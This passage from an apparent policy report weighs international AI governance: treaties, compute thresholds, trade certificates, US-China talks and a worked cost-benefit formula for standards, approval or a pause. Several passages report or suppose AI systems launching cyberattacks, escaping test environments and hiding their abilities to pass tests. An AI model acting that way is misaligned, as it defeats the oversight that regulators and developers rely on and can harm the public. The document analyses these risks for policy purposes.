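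Certified countries would penalize an uncertified country through trade, by refusing goods whose supply chains include its AI and possibly by refusing to sell it chips. A country might have to impose these restrictions to keep its own certificate, so a government that was lenient with an ally would risk losing its own market access. In the original race, if losing those markets takes away 1.5, racing alone is worth 2.5 instead of 4, and a country does better by holding back even if its leaders think AI is harmless.

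A trade penalty could work well against a country with a small market and no chip industry. It would be much weaker against the United States or China, because the countries imposing it would lose American software or Chinese goods. Customs officers would also struggle to find out whether an engineer had used an uncertified model to design a car part.

The proposal covers only civilian AI, so a government could move a forbidden project into its military. This is a large gap, because the fear of losing a military lead is one of the main reasons governments race. Trager and colleagues expect military agreements to take longer and think civilian rules could serve as a trial for them. They also suggest a small group of countries could start and admit others later.

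### A conditional treaty

A treaty could regulate training directly. *International Agreements on AI Safety* (Scholefield, Martin and Barten, 2025) proposes a Conditional AI Safety Treaty that would require audits of any developer training a model above a compute threshold. Auditors would examine the model and the developer's management and information security. An international network of AI safety institutes, the government bodies that test advanced models, could pause development if the risk was unacceptable.

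The proposals disagree about how much training compute should trigger regulation. A treaty draft by Miotti and a co-author sets the threshold at 10^21 FLOP, Trager and colleagues suggest 10^24, and the campaign group PauseAI proposes 10^25. At $2 per chip-hour, runs of those sizes cost about $1,400, $1.4 million and $14 million. The lowest threshold would cover student projects, so inspectors in nearly every country would have to enforce it, while the highest would leave them far fewer companies to inspect. Miotti's draft would have governments meet at least once a year to review the figure.

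Governments would also have to agree on what evidence justifies a pause. Scholefield and colleagues cite the researcher Righetti, who points out that a model that answers biology questions well may not be able to help a novice make a weapon. He would start with the evidence that would convince policymakers, such as a controlled trial with non-experts, and design practical tests from there. Agreeing on evidence matters even more between rivals, since Americans would suspect a Chinese institute of wanting to stop an American company, and Chinese officials would suspect an American institute of the same. An institute that could stop only its own country's companies would face pressure not to do so.

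The institutes' budgets are also very unequal. The American one receives about $10 million a year, roughly an eighth of what Britain's AI Security Institute gets, according to the Associated Press's *UK's Burnham warns the world is at an AI tipping point* (2026). That is very little for a body that might have to judge whether a company may continue a training run costing hundreds of millions of dollars.

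### Non-proliferation, verified limits or a monopoly

Researchers at Oxford and elsewhere have compared these options with how earlier military technologies were governed. In *International governance of advancing artificial intelligence* (2024), Emery-Xu, Jordan and Trager consider three kinds of agreement.

Under non-proliferation, the leading countries keep the technology, stop it from spreading and agree on norms for using it. Emery-Xu and his co-authors find that this is the only multilateral option with a strong precedent for powerful military technology. For AI, the United States and China might keep advanced chips from other countries and agree that a person must make any decision to attack. This would limit the number of countries competing to develop advanced AI, but the two most important would still be competing.

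Verified restrictions would bind the leaders too and address more of the danger. But Emery-Xu and colleagues find no clear example of major powers restricting the development of a powerful military technology without having a ready substitute. The United States, for example, already had nuclear weapons when it gave up its biological weapons. Washington and Moscow agreed to limit missile defences in 1972 because both could still deter an attack with their own missiles, and the United States left that treaty in 2002. Nobody has named a substitute for superintelligence. This history gives supporters of a treaty serious reason for concern, though few of those technologies also risked escaping their owners' control.

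An international monopoly would put the most advanced AI development in one shared institution, such as the consortium Miotti proposed. This would make inspection easier, but countries might have to give up some sovereignty. The Baruch Plan failed partly because the United States wanted controls in place before it gave up its atomic bombs, while the Soviet Union wanted the bombs gone first. The same problem would arise if an American company were asked to hand its best model to an international laboratory.

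The three researchers think it is too early to choose, and recommend starting with steps that would help under all three.

### Nuclear energy, aviation and money laundering

The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) is the usual model for an AI inspectorate. Its inspectors measure nuclear material and check it against what each country has declared. They missed much of Iraq's secret weapons programme before the 1991 Gulf War, and the agency then sought wider access to undeclared sites. Inspectors noticed discrepancies in North Korea's declaration in 1992, but nobody was willing or able to stop the country from building a bomb. It left the Non-Proliferation Treaty in 2003 and tested one three years later.

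The IAEA is a better model for stopping AI from spreading than for restraining the countries that lead in it. Trager and colleagues note that the agency can only refer violations to the UN Security Council, where both the United States and China have a veto. It also works under a treaty that lets five countries keep nuclear weapons and requires everyone else to do without them.

The International Civil Aviation Organization, another UN agency, audits how well governments oversee their airlines, and countries with large markets impose most of the penalties. In 2021 the US aviation regulator decided that Mexico's oversight did not meet international standards. Mexican airlines could keep their existing flights to the United States but could not add new ones until Mexico regained its rating more than two years later. The case shows that restricting market access can make a government improve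 its regulator, and Trager and colleagues want a system close to this for AI. But no country gains an advantage over its rivals by having unsafe aircraft, so aviation doesn't show whether the method would work when countries are racing each other.

The G7 countries founded the Financial Action Task Force in 1989 to fight money laundering. It is not based on a treaty and has about 40 members, but more than 200 countries and territories have committed to its standards. Experts from other countries review each one, and the Task Force publishes lists of those with serious weaknesses. Banks then treat customers there with more suspicion. A 2021 International Monetary Fund working paper estimated that a listing reduces money flowing into a country by an average of 7.6% of its GDP.

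That is a powerful penalty for a body without a treaty, but countries can pass the right laws without catching many criminals. The UN's drugs and crime office estimated in 2011 that authorities seized less than 1% of laundered money. Powerful countries also escape the list. The Task Force did not list the United States, for example, even though reviewers found in 2016 that it did too little to reveal who owned its companies. A certificate for AI laws would probably also be harder on small countries than on large ones.

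### Treaties, panels and red lines

One binding treaty on AI already exists, the Council of Europe's Framework Convention, which opened for signature in September 2024. The United States, Britain and the European Union signed it, but China did not take part in the negotiations. The treaty protects human rights, democracy and the rule of law, mostly through general principles. It exempts national security and most research on systems not yet available for use, so it does little about the races and break-ins discussed here.

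The United Nations has set up a Global Dialogue on AI Governance and a scientific panel much like the Commission that Ho and colleagues proposed. The panel called the July attack on Hugging Face "one of the clearest real-world warnings yet" of how people could lose control of AI, according to Biometric Update's *Who sets the rules for AI agent identity and accountability?*. The panel's broad membership is valuable because seven countries take part in all the other major initiatives and more than 100 take part in none, according to a UN finding cited in Business Standard's *An AI compact*. But the panel can only inform governments, and the Dialogue has no power over developers.

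In September 2025, more than 200 people, including ten Nobel laureates, called for an international agreement on "red lines" for AI. They wanted it working, with strong enforcement, by the end of 2026. Transformer's *Nobel laureates and AI developers call for ‘red lines’ on AI* points out that the signatories did not say what the lines should be. Many, including senior Chinese scientists, had signed an earlier list that would ban AI systems from copying themselves, seeking power, launching cyberattacks on their own or hiding their abilities in tests. As of early December 2026, governments still have no such agreement, although OpenAI's agents arguably crossed the line on cyberattacks in July.

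More governments now want common rules. At the UN's annual meeting in 2026, 135 leaders raised concerns about AI, compared with three in 2017, according to Head Topics' *UN Secretary-General to Host AI Safety Summit in Barbados*. It also reports that 32 countries and the European Commission have signed a call by Norway and Finland to control frontier models. But the organisers of the Barbados summit in November planned no negotiated outcome. Rather than a treaty, UN Secretary-General António Guterres proposed a framework there to help countries build their own safety institutions.

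### Washington and Beijing

President Trump and President Xi agreed in September 2026 to hold a dialogue on AI and set up a channel for warning each other about serious incidents. The White House did not say when the channel would open, which incidents would count or what each side would share, according to InfoCom's *ΗΠΑ και Κίνα συμφώνησαν σε κανάλι επικοινωνίας για περιστατικά ΤΝ* (2026).

If an American company's AI agent escaped during a test and shut down a Chinese hospital, China would see an attack from American servers and have to decide whether to retaliate. A quick message that it was an accident could prevent a crisis, but the American government would first have to know what happened, and no general federal law requires developers to report such incidents. Paul Triolo, a consultant on Chinese technology policy, told VOA that both governments would first need domestic reporting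 systems and would then have to agree on which incidents to report to each other. The incident-reporting rules Congress is considering would therefore also help diplomacy.

In November, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said the two countries also expected to share good practice on testing models before release, Sputnik's *US, China Launch New AI Dialogue* (2026) reports. Later that month Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen. Bessent said afterwards that they had agreed that no major military operation should start without a person involved, according to The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*. This goes further than a 2024 statement by Xi and President Biden, which covered only nuclear weapons. But VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* did not find the agreement in any written statement from the talks. TechRadar's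 *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* notes that neither government has explained how anyone would monitor it. An officer who approves every target a computer suggests, without time to check, might satisfy the agreement.

Trump also announced, again without details, that he and Xi would set up "joint guardrails" for AI, according to KJZZ's *Trump touts meeting with Xi and Putin but offers few results* (2026). This was a notable change for a president who had said regulation would help China win. The announcement came days after his Commerce Department tightened limits on Chinese access to chips and China threatened countermeasures. The two policies are compatible, since rivals can compete over chips and still warn each other about accidents. But an agreement to slow development would need much more trust, and McGuire thinks the modest results of the September summit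 may be close to the most the relationship allows.

### Britain's compact

Britain wants the G20 group of large economies to agree to a broader "Manchester compact" on AI, which Prime Minister Andy Burnham has made the main goal of Britain's G20 presidency in 2027. IBTimes UK's *Andy Burnham Calls for Global AI Safeguards as Risks Near 'Tipping Point'* lists the compact's four aims: people can intervene in AI systems, developers disclose risks and report incidents, independent experts check how companies manage risks, and the public benefits. Britain's AI Security Institute is to propose technical standards before the Miami summit in December 2026.

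Burnham's model is the G20's response to the 2008 financial crisis, when small working groups agreed on principles for each country to apply, according to ABC Color's *Burnham anuncia una alianza de IA con EEUU para proteger "infraestructuras críticas"* (2026). That response led to tougher bank rules. But the crisis had already cost every major economy money, and the United States hosted the first leaders' summit on it. This time, a White House official said Washington would press G20 members not to create new AI oversight bodies, according to Stan's *The US will ask the G20 not to build anything to govern* (2026).

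The G20 also has a long record of agreeing about AI without binding anyone. *The G20's Quiet Rebuttal to the AI Arms Race* (Turobov, 2025) examined 71 G20 documents from 2016 to 2024 and found that their passages on AI governance never used the language of race or rivalry. Turobov sees this as a foundation for cooperation. It may be, but the documents are weak evidence of how members behave, since the United States restricted chip sales to China during the same period. At the 2025 summit, India's prime minister, Narendra Modi, proposed a global AI compact with principles much like Burnham's.

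Politico's sources, cited in enikos.gr's *«Συμμαχία των Προθύμων» για το AI*, describe the British plan as close to a "coalition of the willing" that would still need American and Chinese approval. They expect the talks to be private at first, with little visible progress in Miami.

| Date | Meeting | What its supporters want from it |
|---|---|---|
| December 2026 | G20 summit, Miami | A start to Britain's talks on a compact |
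| 15 December 2026 | UN General Assembly meeting on AI | Political support for the Global Dialogue |
| May 2027 | UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance | Coordination among national rules |
| June 2027 | AI summit, Geneva | A joint safety agenda for middle powers, with red lines |
| 27–28 November 2027 | G20 summit, Manchester | The compact |

### What middle powers could do without the leaders

Countries that do not lead in AI could still set conditions for selling AI in their markets. Gordon LaForge and Robert Orr suggest that India, Japan, South Korea, Brazil, South Africa and the EU countries jointly require independent audits and testing before release, according to PYMNTS's *Middle Powers Can Lead on AI Safety* (2026). They want these countries to arrive at the Geneva summit with a common plan. More than 30 political leaders have also backed a call for an international AI agency.

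Market access is a good way to spread disclosure and testing but a poor way to enforce a pause. Suppose a developer earns $50 billion a year, $15 billion of it in these countries. It would surely spend $50 million on audits to protect those sales, but it would probably not stop a training run that it thought would decide the race.

The middle powers also depend on the leaders. Biometric Update reports that foreign users lost access to Fable 5 and Mythos 5 for 18 days after the United States restricted the models in June 2026. Manthorpe writes in *Andy Burnham’s AI Question* that the cut-off caused a "major panic" among AI thinkers outside the United States. A country whose hospitals and banks run on American models will hesitate to block them.

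The Netherlands, Germany and South Korea have stronger leverage because they supply the chip industry. If they sold only to countries that accepted inspections, they could slow the AI race itself, which conditions on chatbot sales cannot do. But they rely on the United States for military protection, and Dutch chipmaking machines contain American parts that the United States could withhold. They could use this leverage far more easily to support an agreement between the United States and China than to force one.

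## Weighing risk reduction against delay: a worked comparison

A rule that makes an AI catastrophe less likely may also delay useful AI. To compare the two effects, they need a common unit. The formula below counts in years of AI's benefits, where one year is what people would gain from advanced AI in that time:

net value = p × V × s × r − d

| Input | Meaning | What people disagree about |
|---|---|---|
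| p | Chance of a catastrophe without new rules | Whether people can control much more capable AI |
| V | Loss from the catastrophe, in years of AI's benefits | Whether future generations count, and how good life with AI would be |
| s | Chance that the route works as designed | Whether officials will use their powers and other countries will cooperate |
| r | Share of the risk that the route then removes | Whether tests find the real dangers |
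| d | Years of benefit delayed | How far the benefits depend on the most capable models |

The formula subtracts the full delay because even a rule that fails causes delay. The inputs in the next table are invented, and "approval" means the stricter kind of development rules.

| Route | s | r | d | Net value | Best if p × V is |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No new rules | – | – | 0 | 0 | Below 2 |
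| Standards | 0.5 | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.05 × pV − 0.1 | 2 to 4 |
| Approval regime | 0.6 | 0.25 | 0.5 | 0.15 × pV − 0.5 | 4 to 150 |
| Long pause | 0.3 | 0.6 | 5 | 0.18 × pV − 5 | Above 150 |

If p is 10% and V is 100 years, p × V is 10. Standards are then worth 0.4 years, approval is worth 1 year, and the pause loses 3.2 years. The pause becomes better than doing nothing when p × V reaches about 28, but approval remains better than the pause until p × V reaches 150.

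The case for a pause depends heavily on its chance of working. If that chance is halved to 0.15, the pause removes 9% of the risk on average, compared with 15% for approval. It also causes a longer delay, so it is never the best option, however large the danger. But if approval's chance of working is 0.3 instead of 0.6, because officials rarely refuse a licence, the pause is the best option once the danger reaches about 43. Two people who agree on the danger can therefore disagree about a pause because one trusts regulators more.

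### Expert estimates of the danger

AI Impacts, a research group, has surveyed AI researchers four times, in 2016, 2022, 2023 and 2024, according to its *FAQ*. Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026) describes the latest survey, run in December 2024 and published in September 2026. The group sent invitations to 19,874 email addresses of researchers who had published at six leading venues. About 10% replied, and the analysis covers 1,580 people.

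In the main question, researchers estimated how likely future AI advances are to cause "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species". The median answer was 10% and the mean was 18.3%. A year earlier, they were 5% and 16.2%, according to *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026). In *Which Experts Should You Trust on AI Doom?*, Hanania reports that in 2024 a quarter of researchers answered 1% or less and a quarter answered 25% or more. He concludes that the field cannot agree on anything.

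Nine in ten of those invited to take the survey did not answer, and employees of frontier companies are probably underrepresented because they now publish less. Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks* reports that Thomas Dietterich, a former president of the main American AI society, declined to take part in the 2023 round because he thought the questions assumed a doomer's point of view. The results depend heavily on who answers. When researchers put a similar question to the audience at a public event at Harvard, the median was about 50%.

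Other estimates differ in what they measure:

- Müller and Bostrom (2016), in *Future progress in artificial intelligence*, found that experts saw about a one in three chance of a "bad" or "extremely bad" outcome, which is a much wider category than extinction.
- More than 270 experts in a study by the MIT AI Risk Initiative saw a 10% chance of a catastrophe within five years without more safeguards, according to NDTV's *Will AI End Humanity?*. They counted anything that killed more than a million people or cost more than $100 billion.
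- *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) lists personal estimates from below 0.01% (Yann LeCun) to 99.9% (Roman Yampolskiy).
- Marcus Williams of OpenAI reportedly put the risk of extinction at 70% within three years if there is no regulation or coordinated slowdown, according to *Will AI kill us all—or just make mathematicians obsolete?* (2026).
- Geoffrey Hinton called 10% within a decade "not an unreasonable estimate" but added that nobody knows how to estimate it, International Business Times' *Five Leading AI Experts Warn Superintelligence Could Kill Humans* (2026) reports.

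*Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%* (2026) reports how 241 AI models answered the survey question. The models learned from human writing, so their agreement with the researchers is not independent evidence.

Few of these numbers fit the formula without adjustment. The MIT figure assumes no further safeguards, as p does, but $100 billion is about a thousandth of annual world output, so V must be far smaller than it would be for extinction. The AI Impacts question doesn't specify that there will be no further safeguards, so a researcher who believes p is 20% but expects governments to halve the risk would answer 10%.

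With those cautions, the quartiles show how much depends on V. Suppose a year of life counts the same as a year of AI's benefits. V is then 40 if only living people count, since the average person alive today has about 40 years left, and 4,000 if the next 4,000 years of humanity count.

| p | Best route if V is 40 | Best route if V is 4,000 |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | No new rules | Approval |
| 10% | Standards or approval (a tie) | Long pause |
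| 25% | Approval | Long pause |

The researchers disagree about what the danger implies for the pace of development. Portfolio reports that when asked which pace would make them most optimistic about the next five years, 34% chose a faster one, 29% the current one and 34% a slower one.

### Jones on growth against extinction

Economists have studied the same trade-off more carefully. The Stanford economist Charles Jones (2023), in *The A.I. Dilemma*, supposes that AI raises everyone's consumption by 10% for each year people use it, but brings a 1% chance of extinction each year. (He says he made these risks up.) People should keep using the AI until

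value of a year of life ÷ a year's consumption = growth ÷ risk = 10% ÷ 1% = 10

In the United States, a year of life is usually estimated to be worth about $250,000, and a person consumes about $40,000 a year, so a year of life is now worth about 6 times annual consumption. This ratio rises as people get richer, because they have more to lose and an extra dollar matters less to them, and how fast it rises matters for the comparison.

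Economists use γ (gamma) to measure how quickly extra consumption loses its value. If γ is 1, the ratio is 6 plus the natural logarithm of the increase in consumption. It reaches 10 only when people consume e^4, or about 55, times as much as today, which takes 40 years and carries a one in three chance of extinction. If γ is 2, consumption has to rise by only 57%, which takes four and a half years and carries a 4% risk. If the yearly risk is 2% instead of 1%, the target ratio falls from 10 to 5. The ratio is already above 5, so people should stop at once whether γ is 1 or 2.

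Jones's second model has a single gamble at the start. The table gives the highest risk of extinction worth accepting, assuming consumption would grow by 2% a year without AI.

| γ | AI brings 10% growth | AI brings unlimited consumption | AI brings 10% growth and halves death rates |
|---|---|---|---|
| About 1 | 35% | 93% | 57% |
| 2 | 4.9% | 7.1% | 29% |
| 3 | 1.9% | 2.6% | 26.5% |

For γ of 2 or 3, even unlimited wealth justifies only a small risk, because a person can enjoy only so much of it. Longer lives justify a much larger risk, since extra years do not lose their value in the same way. At the surveyed researchers' median estimate of 10%, the gamble would not be worth taking for wealth alone, but it would be if AI doubled life expectancy from 100 to 200 years, as the last column assumes.

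Giving more weight to future people lowers the acceptable risk from AI towards zero if AI brings no medical progress. If AI does bring medical progress, the acceptable risk can exceed 90%, because every later generation would also live longer. That result makes selfish impatience an unlikely explanation for wanting fast AI, though it assumes there is no slower way to get the same medicine.

Jones mostly leaves out the possibility that waiting makes AI safer. In *‘The AI Dilemma: Growth vs Existential Risk’*, Houlden (2024) extended Jones's model to cover pauses. In August 2025 he reported a coding error, and the corrected results favour a pause for some inputs.

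### Bostrom on when to launch

The philosopher Nick Bostrom (2026), in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, makes waiting the central question. He counts only people alive now, who have about 40 years left on average. He assumes that a successful superintelligence would keep everyone as healthy as a 20-year-old, which would raise life expectancy to about 1,400 years. If the only choice is now or never, launching raises life expectancy whenever

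(1 − risk of extinction) × 1,400 > 40

which holds for any risk below about 97%.

People could also wait while researchers make the system safer. In Bostrom's basic timing model, 2.5% of people die each year before launch, and safety work cuts the remaining risk by a fixed share each year. The best wait is

wait = (1 ÷ k) × ln[p₀ × (m₀ + k) ÷ (m₀ − m₁)]

where p₀ is the risk today, k is the rate at which it falls, and m₀ and m₁ are the death rates before and after launch (1/40 and 1/1,400). If safety work removes a tenth of the risk each year, k is 0.105. The best wait is then zero for a starting risk of 10%, about eight months for 20%, and a little over nine years for 50%.

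In this example, if waiting is worthwhile at all, it stops being worthwhile once the risk has fallen to about 19%. At that point, another year would cut the risk by about two percentage points. But 2.5% of people would die during that year, and about four-fifths of them would have survived an immediate launch, so the deaths offset the reduction in risk. The arithmetic is correct if one accepts the assumptions, though many people will find it monstrous to accept a 19% chance of extinction on these grounds.

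Those assumptions also change the formula at the start of this section, in which delay only postpones the benefit, because a person who dies during the delay never gets it. If the benefit is 1,400 years of life, the average person loses about 35 years (2.5% of 1,400) for each year of delay. The five-year pause means a loss of about 165 years instead of 5, and with the invented values of s and r it is not better than approval at any p. Approval means a loss of about 17 years and becomes the best route once p is above roughly 10%.

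In Bostrom's more detailed models, the best plan is often to build the dangerous system quickly, then pause for months or a few years before fully deploying it. He expects safety work to go fastest just after the system exists, when researchers can study it directly, and to slow down once they have solved the easier problems. He also models tests that more dangerous systems fail more often. With such tests, launching after good results and continuing to work after bad ones is better than launching on a fixed date.

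The biggest objection is that the analysis gives no weight to future generations. Bostrom's 2003 paper showed that if they do count, even a very long delay can be worthwhile when it lowers the risk of extinction. In a note on the forum version of *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, he says he had planned to include a version that counts them but left it out for length. Olle Haggstrom, in *full speed ahead*, reads the paper as an argument for accelerating AI, which he finds abhorrent in the present circumstances, though Bostrom says his analysis doesn't by itself support any particular policy. His result also depends on the large assumption that a successful superintelligence would quickly deliver rejuvenation to nearly everyone.

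### What the formula leaves out

Rules can increase the danger, for instance if a pause hands the lead to a less careful country. Suppose a pause that fails raises the risk by 5%. It fails 70% of the time, so the average reduction drops from 18% to 14.5%, slightly below approval's 15%. The pause then never wins. (This assumes that a failed approval regime does no harm, which is generous to approval.)

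The formula also adds everyone's gains and losses together, including those of people who would refuse the gamble but can't opt out of it. Bostrom points out that old, sick and poor people have less to lose from a gamble and less time to wait for better odds. Jones finds that people in poor countries would accept more risk than rich people would for higher living standards. Both points favour speed if the benefits reach those people, but neither Bostrom nor Jones shows that this would happen.

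Concentration of power is hard to express in years. The control needed to enforce a global pause could outlast the reason for the pause, while adding no new rules could give enormous power to whichever company or government gets ahead. Legislators could reasonably make limits on such power a separate requirement for any option, whatever its net value.

Finally, the formula compares choices as if governments chose only once. Jones cites work by Daron Acemoglu and Todd Lensman, who show that delaying a technology's adoption can be best if its harms are partly irreversible.

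### The Collingridge dilemma

David Collingridge, a British scholar of technology policy, described the problem of timing in a 1980 book. While a technology is new, society can change it easily but does not know what to change. By the time the harm is obvious, companies, jobs and habits depend on the technology, and changing it is slow and expensive. The designers of early cars, for example, could not have foreseen the suburbs that would be built around driving, and removing cars now would mean rebuilding those suburbs.

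For AI, waiting would improve estimates of p and r. But a pause that has a 0.3 chance of working now would become less likely to work as chips spread and more businesses came to depend on the models. By the time a government knew that a pause was necessary, the pause might no longer work.

Collingridge's answer was to prefer decisions that are easy to correct. Like radical optionality, this favours cheap preparation over either extreme, and the formula can roughly estimate what that preparation is worth. Suppose there is an 80% chance that p × V is 20 and a 20% chance that it is 400, and nobody yet knows which. The average is 96, so approval is the best single choice, worth 13.9 years.

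Now suppose that good tests will reveal which case is true and that a register of chips keeps the pause's chance of working at 0.3. The government can then use approval in the milder case (2.5 years) and the pause in the dangerous one (67 years), for an average of 15.4. Without the register, the pause's chance of working falls to 0.15, approval is better in both cases, and the average stays at 13.9. The tests and the register together are therefore worth up to 1.5 years of AI's benefits in this example.

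The tests don't have to be perfect. If they miss half of the dangerous cases and give a false alarm in a tenth of the mild ones, the average is still about 14.3.

### Putting the routes in sequence

Regulators can therefore take the routes in sequence, using each to prepare for the next. Standards would come first because an approval regime needs agreed tests. Technical bodies would define what counts as an attempted break-out, how testers should try to provoke one, and how to report the result. International standards take years to finish, so regulators would have to start with drafts.

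This work could make up for the delay it causes by improving approval. When p × V is 10, raising the chance that approval works from 0.6 to 0.7 is worth 0.25 years, more than the 0.1 years of delay that standards add in the example.

The approval regime would then use the tests to decide whether to approve training, internal use and release. It would also show how well the tests work. If models that passed often caused serious incidents afterwards, the regulator would know that its tests were missing something, and it should lower its estimate of r.

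The law would set the condition for a pause in advance. For example, frontier training might stop if independent testers found that a model had tried to escape its test environment in more than 1 in 10,000 runs, and the developer could not fix this within 90 days. The law would also need to define the training that must stop and name a body to measure the condition. The chip register and inspectors must already be in place, because the government could not set them up in 90 days.

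Bostrom gives reasons to write the condition carefully. A pause that comes too early can look pointless and make people unwilling to accept a later one. A pause can become permanent by accident if each year's officials see a reason to wait one more year. The law should therefore also state which test results would end the pause, and require the legislature to vote again if no one has achieved them by a set date.

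Any such sequence is weakest before the trigger. A model that hides its abilities would pass the tests, and a company could cross the dangerous threshold between two rounds of testing. Someone who thinks such failures are likely should set the trigger low and accept more false alarms, while someone who expects AI to extend lives soon would set it higher. Officials would also have to act on the result while a company's investors, and perhaps the President, urged them to test again.
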